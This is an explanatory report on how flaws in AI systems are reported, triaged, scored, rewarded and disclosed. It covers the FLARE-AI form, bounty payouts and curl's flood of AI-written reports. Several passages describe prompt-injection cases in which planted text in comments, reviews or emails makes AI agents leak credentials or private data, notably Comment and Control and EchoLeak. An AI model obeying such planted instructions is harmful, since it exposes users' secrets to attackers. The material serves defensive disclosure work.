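1. Finders don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
2. The scope is often unclear, and each system sorts flaws into different categories. Google, for example, describes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty.
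3. The forms collect different information. They range from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Only CERT/CC and Google collect information about whether the flaw is already public.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. Eight of the 12 have some process for sharing them, but there is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.
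5. Finders get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Of the 12, only the AI Incident Database provides it on its form.

The number of fields is a poor measure of a form's quality. OpenAI's seven-field Bugcrowd form covers 11 of the kinds of information the researchers looked for, while its separate form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields but covers only eight of those kinds.

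Some of the comparison is already out of date. The Anthropic form, one of the three that allow anonymity, appears to belong to the unpaid programme that Anthropic closed to new reports in May 2026. The OECD's entry is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, so ordinary finders cannot use it to submit reports.

### What coordinators and databases do with a report

Organisations that accept reports about any company's AI do very different jobs, and a finder who picks the wrong one could expose an unfixed flaw.

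| Organisation | What to send | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | A vulnerability in any vendor's product | Reviews it, contacts vendors and may publish a notice |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | A security incident, especially in government or critical infrastructure | Helps with the response and analyses the threat |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack on an AI system | Studies how attackers work and how to stop them |
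| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A vulnerability or hazard | Lists it publicly |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or a near miss that the news media have covered | Adds it to a public record |
| AIAAIC, an independent repository | An incident or controversy | Adds it to a public record |

CERT/CC is the best choice for an unfixed flaw that affects several vendors. The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says it has had a team for AI security incidents since 2023 and that finders can reach the team through CERT/CC's ordinary form. CERT/CC's notices from early 2025 cover both jailbreaks and conventional security flaws, such as one that let attackers run code through the data-analysis tool PandasAI.

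CISA would be more useful if an attacker had hijacked a power company's AI agent. The public databases help researchers find patterns and buyers learn a product's history, but a finder should normally wait for a fix before sending technical details to these databases. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that AVID and the AI Incident Database had no way to coordinate disclosure or let vendors reply.

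The US government opened another clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It collects software vulnerabilities found with AI's help (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026), so it is not a general channel for flaws in AI products. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had oversold it, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

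### The 2024 and 2025 proposals

FLARE-AI builds on two earlier proposals. In the first, Cattell and colleagues proposed that reports compare how a model behaves with how its maker describes it. That description can be precise. In their example, the maker of a malware detector promises that it will wrongly flag at most one harmless file in 1,000 for any customer with over 100 devices.

A finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor would check that the samples support the report, then decide whether they contradict its description of the model. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could see data the vendor kept confidential from the finder. The vendor would keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions, because a flaw that disappears can return.

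Since the vendor writes the description, it could promise very little and then reject almost every report. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a rule for common uses, though they don't set a threshold for how common a use must be. If enough people ask a general chatbot for medical advice, for example, flaws in that advice become reportable even if the vendor never planned for that use.

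Organisers tested the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 with a documented model, a submission site and a panel. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the event showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. The event is weaker evidence that a company would accept a panel's ruling on its main product, because the vendor had agreed to take part.

The second proposal came from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Longpre and Appel summarise its main ideas as a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would send each report to everyone who might need to act, from suppliers of training data to app developers and government agencies. It would also set publication dates for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

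FLARE-AI provides the standard report and the routing, but not the panel or the authority to set a publication date for everyone. Finders and vendors still need a coordinator like CERT/CC when they disagree.

### Filling in the FLARE-AI form

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a public demo on 1 July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Its reporting form has eight steps. Finders must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30.

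In step 1, the finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the type of report.

| | Someone could misuse the flaw | The flaw does not lend itself to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
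| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

This grid separates vulnerabilities from hazards more clearly than the study's written definitions do.

In step 2, finders name the affected system or choose "unknown", and they can leave contact details. The middle steps cover the impact, description, evidence and plans for publication. Finders see only the questions that fit their earlier answers, so someone reporting a hazard doesn't have to describe an attacker. When finders choose a product, the form links to the vendor's policies, which makes it easier to name the rule that the flaw breaks.

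In step 8, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The form suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on the earlier answers. It produces a file that recipients' software can sort automatically and convert into the formats that CERT/CC and AVID use.

The form handles child sexual abuse material separately because possessing or sending it can be a crime, even as evidence. If the finder answers yes to the third question, the form blocks the ordinary report and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. Child safety experts recommended organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

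Some of these experts also suggested a second report that would name the model but contain no prompts or images. This is a good idea, because a complete block protects the finder but may leave the model's developer unaware of the problem. The developer could start investigating from the model's name alone.

### What the designers have tested

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and three worked for bounty platforms. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so most of the form's fields are optional.

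Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. These sessions show that people could use the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs.

The study's sample report suggests that a standard form won't prevent all confusion. The sample describes researchers extracting part of a model through OpenAI's API. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but gives results for two other models, ada and babbage. It also records that real-world harm has occurred, although it describes a research test. OpenAI's staff would still have had to write back to clarify these points.

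At launch, the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one connection, to CERT/CC's case-handling system, VINCE. CERT/CC's staff review the reports, contact the affected vendors if needed, and can issue CVE identifiers.

### One jailbreak and three vendors

Suppose a finder discovers a jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write convincing scam emails. It works in 34 of 50 attempts on OpenAI's model, 21 of 50 on Google's and 6 of 50 on Anthropic's. The finder wants to tell all three companies, and asks CERT/CC to look for other companies whose models have the same problem.

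| Recipient | Separate reports | With FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fill in the content form (12 to 15 fields) | Select OpenAI |
| Google | Use the feedback tool inside the product | Select Google |
| Anthropic | Send an email to its model safety address | Select Anthropic |
| CERT/CC | Fill in its form (23 to 29 fields) | Select CERT/CC |

Without FLARE-AI, the finder has to describe the jailbreak four times and may leave out different details each time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a dozen such reports could take a day or more.

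With FLARE-AI, the finder describes the jailbreak once. Nobody has yet suffered harm, but a fraudster could use the jailbreak, so the form classifies it as a vulnerability. The finder should enter the results for each model separately, because a single figure of 61 successes in 150 attempts would hide that one model resisted far better than the others. If FLARE-AI can't yet deliver to one of the four recipients, the finder can download the report and send it by hand.

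The finder should also give every recipient the same publication date, so that no company exposes the others by publishing first.

FLARE-AI does not replace a bounty programme, so a finder who hopes for a reward should report directly to the programme, especially if it pays only the first person to report a flaw. Smaller companies that build on these models may not hear about a flaw, because nobody has a complete list of the products built on each model. The shop whose chatbot uses one of these models would have to learn of the jailbreak from the model's maker or a CERT/CC notice. Longpre and colleagues leave this supply-chain problem for future work.

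### Leaks, rivals and noise

A central list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports by default. But its technical design lets recipients retrieve past reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store them. The designers should explain who would store the reports and for how long.

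Sending a report to many organisations is risky even without a central list. If each of 12 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The finder should therefore begin with the companies that can fix the flaw and, if necessary, one coordinator. FLARE-AI may suggest public databases at the same time. It is designed to give them only public information, but finders should still check the list of recipients before sending anything.

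Companies also have little reason to warn their competitors. FLARE-AI avoids this problem because the finder contacts each company directly, but it cannot make any of them respond. CERT/CC told seven vendors about the 2025 jailbreaks but could publish only one statement. Some vendors may dislike a shared report that shows rivals how badly their model performed. The finder could instead send each company its own results and name the other companies that have been told.

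Noise is the hardest of these problems to solve. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, and a poor report could now waste the time of a dozen teams instead of one. Bounty programmes are already struggling with reports written by AI. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that people might submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested using software that compares the meaning of reports to catch duplicates.

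It would also help if FLARE-AI required the steps, attempts and results for each model before sending a report to more than one vendor. Someone who has seen a single bad answer could still report it to the company responsible without running 50 tests.

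## Checking reports, rating severity and paying

When a report arrives, the vendor's staff try to reproduce the flaw, check whether somebody has already reported it, confirm that it is in scope, rate its severity and decide what to pay. Some teams change the order to save money. Elastic's AI checker, for example, assesses scope and plausibility first and rejects about 70% of reports without running the attack. This screening works less well for AI flaws, because nobody can tell whether a prompt will work just by reading it.

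### Reproducing a flaw that comes and goes

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts agent hijacks only if they work at least half the time. A report of 7 successes in 10 tries doesn't prove that a hijack meets this threshold, because one with a true success rate of 40% would do at least that well about one time in 18.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fits a result:

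(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 successes in 10 tries, the interval is (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40% to 89%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% | Fails |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% | Unsettled |
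| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% | Passes narrowly |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | Passes |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% | Unsettled |

The number of tries needed to clear the threshold is roughly 0.96 ÷ (p − 0.5)², where p is the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeds 70% of the time needs about 25 tries, but one that succeeds 55% of the time needs nearly 400. A vendor with a threshold should therefore say how many tries it expects. The top row matters for dangerous flaws because staff who fail ten times in a row have ruled out a 50% success rate but not a 20% one.

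The formula assumes that the tries are independent and alike. Each one needs the same model version and settings, and a fresh chat, since earlier answers in a conversation affect later ones. The formula also assumes that the finder reports every try. Someone who runs five batches of ten on that 40% attack has about a one in four chance of getting 7 or more successes in at least one batch. The vendor should run its own batch instead of relying on the finder's count.

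Both sides also need to agree on what counts as a success. The tester could put an invented order number in a second test account and have a simple program search the shop chatbot's answers for it. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to checking findings with ordinary deterministic programs instead of language models. Such a check works well for leaked data and forbidden actions, but an expert still has to read an answer about a pathogen to judge whether it is dangerous.

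### Duplicates and plain bugs

Two reports can describe the same flaw in different words. At the software company Splunk, reports count as duplicates only if they share both the root cause and the affected operation, according to Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*. If a shop chatbot's order lookup never checks who is asking, twenty prompts that exploit this count as one flaw. If text planted in a product review makes the chatbot email orders to a stranger, that is a separate flaw.

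The rule is harder to apply to a weakness inside the model, because nobody may know the root cause. The practical test is whether the fix for one report also stops the other, so the vendor may not know whether they share a cause until it has a fix. It would be fairer to leave the second report open until then than to close it on a guess.

Staff also have to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Elastic's checker identifies the realistic attacker and checks whether that person already has equivalent access and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. A reported flaw is usually not a vulnerability if only an administrator can exploit it and it only lets them do something they are already allowed to do.

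AI tools are bad at this distinction. The best-documented example comes from curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations. curl is not an AI product, but its maintainers publish unusually full records of their triage. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three weren't bugs, and the last was "completely wrong" because its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team might have confirmed more a year earlier, since it had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing.

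### Where CVSS fits badly

Many vendors rate severity with CVSS, which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by combining how easy it is to exploit with how much damage it does. Under version 3.1, which Elastic uses, the scorer makes eight choices. For the shop's leaking chatbot, they might be:

| What the scorer rates | Choice |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the internet |
| Complexity of the attack | Low |
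| Access the attacker needs first | An ordinary customer account |
| Action needed from the victim | None |
| Damage beyond the vulnerable system | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High |
| Loss of integrity | None |
| Loss of availability | None |

The resulting score is 6.5, or medium. It falls to 4.3 if the scorer considers order details a minor loss. The score instead rises to 7.5, or high, if the chatbot also answers people without an account. Elastic finds that analysts often underestimate the access an attacker needs, wrongly claim that damage spreads to other systems, or assume the worst damage theoretically possible.

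AI flaws cause three further problems.

CVSS doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds. The tester in the shop example got the orders in 7 of 20 attempts. A scorer could treat this unreliability as high complexity, which lowers the score to 5.3, or ignore it because the attacker can try again. There is no option in between, so an attack that works 5% of the time can get the same score as one that works 95% of the time.

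The damage also depends on what the model can access. Planted text may make a chatbot with no access to other services give a silly answer, while the same text can make an agent with access to email send out private files. A single severity score for the model would therefore be wrong for most of the products built on it. CVSS 4.0 helps by scoring damage to connected systems separately.

CVSS is least suited to rating harmful output. If there is no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the score is 0, however dangerous the output. Read strictly, CVSS would give 0 to a jailbreak that draws out instructions for a biological weapon, although OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal one. A scorer could count the bypassed safeguard as a loss of integrity, but the score would still not reflect how many people could die. OpenAI avoids the problem by tying that reward to a fixed challenge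 instead of a severity score.

Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI systems. It groups flaws by what the attacker does, such as manipulating a model's answers, tampering with the model itself, or extracting information from it, and rates them from low to critical by their security consequence. A prompt injection that steals another user's data with no action from the victim ranks above one that needs the victim to click something. The table is quicker to apply than CVSS and easier to explain to a finder. But it is a security table, so it offers little help with biased or dangerous advice, and staff must still decide how much an attack matters if it works only some of the time.

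The curl team also uses four plain severity levels because, Stenberg writes, "we basically don't believe in CVSS scoring". It compares each new report with its recent decisions. An AI vendor could do the same by keeping a short file of past ratings with the reasons for each.

### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI bases its rewards for security flaws on their severity. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the maximum would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 the company kept the top base reward at $100,000 and raised most of the others. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. These increases matter more to most finders than the headline figure of $172,000, which few will come close to earning.

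A payout now has several parts:

1. The base bounty depends on severity. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.
2. A high-quality report earns a multiplier on the base. OpenAI values a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and proves the impact.
3. A loyalty scheme with five tiers pays larger bonuses to finders in the higher tiers.
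4. Short campaigns pay extra for flaws in newly launched features.

Suppose a finder reports a critical flaw in ChatGPT and OpenAI sets the base payment at $20,000. The 1.25 multiplier and 10% loyalty bonus below are invented for illustration.

| Part of the payout | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base bounty | | $20,000 |
| Added for report quality | $20,000 × 0.25 | $5,000 |
| Added for loyalty | $20,000 × 0.10 | $2,000 |
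| Total | | $27,000 |

At the top, the ceiling limits the real bonuses to $72,000 on a $100,000 base, or 72%. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) includes campaign bonuses in the $172,000 total, so a finder who reports a flaw in an older feature would probably get less. If the same 72% applied to the $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical flaw, the payout would be $51,600.

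Paying for quality makes sense because a good demonstration saves the vendor's engineers time. The loyalty bonus is harder to defend on those grounds, because a newcomer can earn less than a returning finder for an identical report. OpenAI presumably offers it so that skilled finders keep coming back instead of working on another company's products.

HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague, told Zorz that routine findings will become harder to earn money from across the market, since vendors can find them with their own tools. OpenAI's larger rewards for medium-severity flaws do not fit that prediction, at least for now.

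### Why curl stopped paying

A vendor can pay good finders only if its staff have time to pick out their reports from the rest. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), the curl project received three or four reports a week in September 2025. Its seven-person security team took anywhere from hours to several days to assess each one. Language models had made up many of the reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) dissects one that named a nonexistent function and included a fabricated record of a crash.

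By January 2026 the share of reports that the team could confirm had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to linux.org.ru's *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). A simple illustration shows what that does to a small team. Suppose every report takes one hour to check. The cost of each valid finding is that hour divided by the valid share:

- at 15%, 1 ÷ 0.15 = about 7 hours
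- at 5%, 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 hours

The curl project had run its bug bounty through HackerOne since 2019. It stopped paying at the end of January to remove the incentive for bad reports, as Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. Joshua Rogers, a successful bug hunter who uses AI himself, thought this was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

| 2026 | What happened at curl |
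|---|---|
| 31 January | The bounty ends and reports move to GitHub |
| 1 March | Reports return to HackerOne, still without rewards |
| April | Reports arrive at a little over twice the 2025 rate |
| July | The team takes no vulnerability reports for a month |
| October | About ten new reports a day arrive for several days |
| 26 October | Low- and medium-severity reports move to a public page on GitHub |
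| 5 December | The team has 19 CVEs awaiting publication and postpones 25 new AI findings until after a release |

The curl project's move to GitHub lasted a month. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) lists 15 shortcomings of GitHub's reporting system. For example, GitHub emailed the full text of every private report, and the team could not publish invalid reports or discuss a report without the finder seeing the discussion. It is useful for any vendor to check for these problems before choosing a reporting tool.

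It is unclear how well ending the rewards worked. Reports fell at first, although Stenberg suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address. By April they were arriving at double the old rate, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 11 April 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have been practically gone since the spring, even though every recent report involved AI. The end of payments may have driven away careless senders, but AI models also improved in the same months, which could explain the change too.

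Accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle than fake ones. Staff can dismiss a report about a made-up function in minutes, but a real oddity in the code takes far longer to assess. If each report took an hour, ten a day would be more than a full-time job, however many were valid. The team couldn't ignore minor vulnerabilities either, because finders can appeal to the CVE programme and get an identifier from someone else.

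So curl now requires finders to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly, where anyone can help judge and fix them, and keeps only high and critical ones private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Finders might also post a serious flaw by mistake, but he considers this unlikely because they almost never understate their findings. Four weeks later, his *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026 reported that more volunteers were helping and that mistaken vulnerability reports were easier to turn into ordinary bug reports.

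This is a sensible exception to coordinated disclosure for open-source software, but most AI companies should not copy it. Volunteers can't inspect a hosted chatbot and write a patch, as they can with curl, so publishing an unfixed leak would help mainly attackers.

### The flood on the platforms

HackerOne saw the same surge. Lee writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that report volume more than doubled across the industry after more advanced AI models came out in February. Public programmes were affected more than private ones because anyone with a scanning tool can submit to them. Open-source software attracted even more reports, many of them duplicates, because different people ran similar tools on the same code.

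If Lee is right about private programmes, the private half of GitHub's split bounty, which Hale reported in July 2026, should receive less noise. GitHub will still need staff to read reports sent to the public half, and talented researchers it doesn't know will depend on that half to get noticed. Nitu mentions two smaller companies that went further. Superthread closed its programme, and Winston AI, which makes a detector for AI-written text, temporarily closed its public bounty.

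Sending a report costs much less than checking one. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost $128,000 in labour. That is about 9 cents to generate a finding and $36 to check it. Contrast may have picked a dramatic case to help sell its tools, but even a gap a tenth as large would overwhelm a small team.

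### Letting AI do the checking

Vendors have responded with their own AI. The time savings they report cover different amounts of work, so the figures can't be used to rank the vendors.

| Who | Time per report by hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, validation only | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Elastic, a typical report | 30 to 60 minutes | About $2, plus a human decision |
| Splunk, up to a proposed verdict | 2 to 3 hours, or 5 to 6 for complex cases | Up to 20 times faster |

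The HackerOne figures come from Anthropic, which supplies the model. Checking Elastic's 1,390 reports from the first half of 2026 by hand would have taken between 695 and 1,390 hours, so even a mediocre automated checker could save a lot of work.

Elastic's headline result, 85% agreement with human decisions, is weaker than it sounds. If humans had accepted only 15% of the reports, a program that rejected everything would also agree with them 85% of the time. A more informative measure is precision, the share of the AI's acceptances that humans had also accepted. In a sample of 300 reports, Elastic raised precision from 52% to 68% over five rounds of adjustment, so about a third of the AI's acceptances were still wrong by human standards. Rejecting valid reports matters more to finders, and Elastic found that its checker was too sceptical about one common type of web vulnerability.

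An AI that checks reports is vulnerable to prompt injection. A dishonest finder could hide an instruction in a report telling the AI to raise the severity rating or approve a reward. Vendors of AI products can't simply filter out such text, because an honest report about prompt injection has to include the planted instruction as evidence. Elastic limits the damage by keeping the HackerOne credentials away from the AI and leaving every final decision to a person. Splunk treats the text of a report only as evidence and has two AI reviewers work separately before it compares their findings, and its staff still decide on bounties.

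### Whom each remedy shuts out

Every defence against bad reports also stops some good ones.

| Remedy | What it does | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation limits | Put finders with a good record first | Newcomers, including AI specialists who have never joined a bounty |
| Refundable deposits | Make guessing in bulk expensive | People who can't pay or don't trust the vendor's judgement |
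| Required proof | Weeds out invented reports | Customers who saw a failure once, and finders of rare failures |
| AI triage | Makes each check cheaper | Finders whose unusual flaw resembles a type the vendor usually rejects |
| Private programmes | Limit who can send reports | Anyone without an invitation |
| Ending rewards | Removes the money from guessing | Finders who need the income |

Deposits would mainly penalise people who submit many invalid reports. If a vendor kept a $20 deposit for each invalid report, someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time would lose $380 for each valid one, while someone who is right half the time would lose only $20. But vendors and finders often disagree in good faith about AI flaws, and a vendor that can call almost anything "expected behaviour" would profit from doing so. Deposits would be fair only if someone other than the vendor settled disputes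 or received the money.

Reputation limits select reporters by their past results and don't exclude machines, as XBOW's place on the leaderboard shows. That is probably right, since a valid report from a machine is as useful as one from a person.

Requiring a working demonstration is the best first step in checking reports, although it filters out less than it used to. Stenberg notes that producing one was once a hard part of a finder's job and now takes "a prompt or two". The requirement still helps the vendor, because staff can run a demonstration much faster than they can read hundreds of lines of AI-written prose.

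The shop could require such proof only for reports that seek a reward, so that a worried customer can still report a problem without it. It could also limit how many reports a new finder may have open at once. The curl project limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. The same limit on reports would make someone with 200 scanner results choose the best two, without affecting a newcomer who has one good finding.

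## Fixing the flaw and telling the public

After confirming a report, a vendor has to choose a remedy and decide what to tell its users. With ordinary software, vendors usually announce a patch when they release it, because it protects people only if they hear about it and install it. AI vendors often have no complete fix, and some have fixed what they could and told users very little.

### Five remedies and what each leaves exposed

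Suppose the shop's chatbot reads product reviews, and someone plants text in a review that makes the chatbot email customers' orders to a stranger. The shop has five options.

| Remedy | What the shop would do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the code | Make the order lookup return only the logged-in customer's orders | That customer's own orders, and anyone still running an older copy of the software |
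| Narrow the permissions | Stop the chatbot from sending email | Whatever the chatbot can still read or change |
| Retrain or filter | Train the model to ignore instructions in reviews, or screen reviews for them | Wordings that the training or the filter misses |
| Change the documentation | Warn staff not to connect the chatbot to both reviews and email | Anyone who doesn't read or follow the warning |
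| Decline to act | Nothing | Every user |

The first two remedies work even if the planted text fools the model, because the chatbot no longer has the data or the means to send it. Retraining and filtering only make the model harder to fool. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a shop should not rely on that to protect its customers' addresses.

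Vendors resist narrowing a product's permissions because that makes it less useful. A chatbot that can't send email, for example, can't send receipts. The shop could let the chatbot email only the address on the customer's account, which would stop the theft while still allowing receipts.

A warning in the documentation is useful alongside any of the other remedies, but it is a weak substitute for them. A vendor can reasonably decline to act if the harm is trivial, as long as it tells the finder of its decision and lets them publish.

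### Comment and Control

The best-documented example of vendors choosing among these remedies involves three AI agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically after events such as someone proposing a change to a project. Many projects use it to run an AI agent that reviews the change or answers a question. The agent needs credentials, such as the key to a paid AI service or a token that lets it edit the project.

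Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that an outsider could plant instructions in the titles and comments these agents read. The agent followed the instructions and posted the project's credentials where the outsider could collect them. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how he first found the problem in an Anthropic agent. He then confirmed it in Google's and GitHub's agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

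| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub (owned by Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Channel | HackerOne | Google's own reward programme | HackerOne |
| Known dates | Reported October 2025, paid November | Paid before 15 April 2026 | Paid March 2026 |
| Severity | Critical: 9.3, later raised to 9.4 | No public rating | At first "Informative", meaning no action needed |
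| Reward | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Response | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |
| CVE or advisory by 15 April 2026 | None | None | None |

Anthropic initially took the report seriously, asking whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens and raising the severity when it learned that it could. GitHub closed the report it had received, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then analyzed the agent's code and showed that his attack bypassed a filter GitHub had built to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid.

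Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, at least 166 days after he reported the flaw to Anthropic. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes him as saying he knew "for sure" that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version". Projects often pin a tool to one version so that an update can't break anything. Users of a pinned version don't get the fix until they choose to update, and these users had received no notice to do so.

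The vendors have a case. Anthropic said that its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". As Guan acknowledges, GitHub does not by default give credentials to jobs started by a change from an outsider's copy of a project, so only projects that had altered this setting were at risk from such changes. The attack on GitHub's own agent also required a project member to assign the planted task to the agent, although the dangerous part of the task was hidden from that person. The Next Web says that vulnerabilities of this kind have already been exploited in real attacks, but it names no attack that used this one.

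These points mean that fewer people were at risk, but they don't explain the lack of a public warning. Projects could have learned from a short advisory that they needed to check the setting, update the agent and replace any credentials it had held.

The fixes were also partial. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google's new instructions left its agent with the same tools. Anthropic's agent could still run other commands, and Guan believes that a reworded attack would work, though he did not try a full bypass after the fix. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not, because a vendor can't think of every dangerous command in advance. GitHub's experience supports his recommendation, since the attack got past all three protections it had placed around its agent.

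The $100 reward looks odd for a flaw with a severity of 9.4. Anthropic's public bounty opened three weeks after Guan's post and at least lists its $100 rate for documentation warnings in advance. Its rules also class flaws in GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless they affect a core product. They still do not commit Anthropic to warning users.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft handled a similar flaw differently in 2025. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email with planted text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, send some of that material to an attacker without the victim clicking anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

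| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Security reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Security publish, with the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity of 9.3 |

Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to install anything. The process was slow; a 90-day deadline would have run out by 1 May at the latest. But by the end, every Copilot customer could find out what had been wrong, how serious it was and that Microsoft had fixed it.

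Both cases involved planted text, stolen secrets and a severity score above 9. The Copilot flaw received a CVE even though customers had no action to take, while some users of Anthropic's agent needed to update but had no CVE to alert them. The difference therefore came from the vendors' choices. The Next Web suggests that companies stay quiet partly because there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents, but EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, shows that the existing CVE system can work for an AI product.

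### When "by design" is a fair answer

Vendors often reply that a product is behaving as they intended. This is a good answer when users knowingly accepted the risk and can easily avoid it. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run one of those files. Under Anthropic's rules, whoever switches the mode on is responsible for this. That seems fair, because the user chooses the mode and can switch it off.

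The answer is weaker for Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security problems in code that may come from strangers. Someone who installs it would reasonably expect it to withstand attacks from those strangers, or at least expect a warning beforehand that it can't. Anthropic added that warning only after Guan's report. GitHub's reply has a different problem, since a company that builds a filter to protect credentials can't easily claim that bypassing it is part of the design.

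Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, or MCP, produced a larger dispute. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent access to something like a database. An application can connect to a server by starting it on the same computer, using whatever command is in the application's settings. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that many products let outsiders influence those settings, so an attacker could make the product run a command of their own. OX Security wanted Anthropic to restrict which commands the official software kits for building MCP products would run. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected, and left developers to check what reaches the settings.

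Anthropic is right about the simplest case, where a programmer types a command into their own settings and wants the computer to run it. The protocol has to start programs to do its job, and blocking unfamiliar commands would break many legitimate servers.

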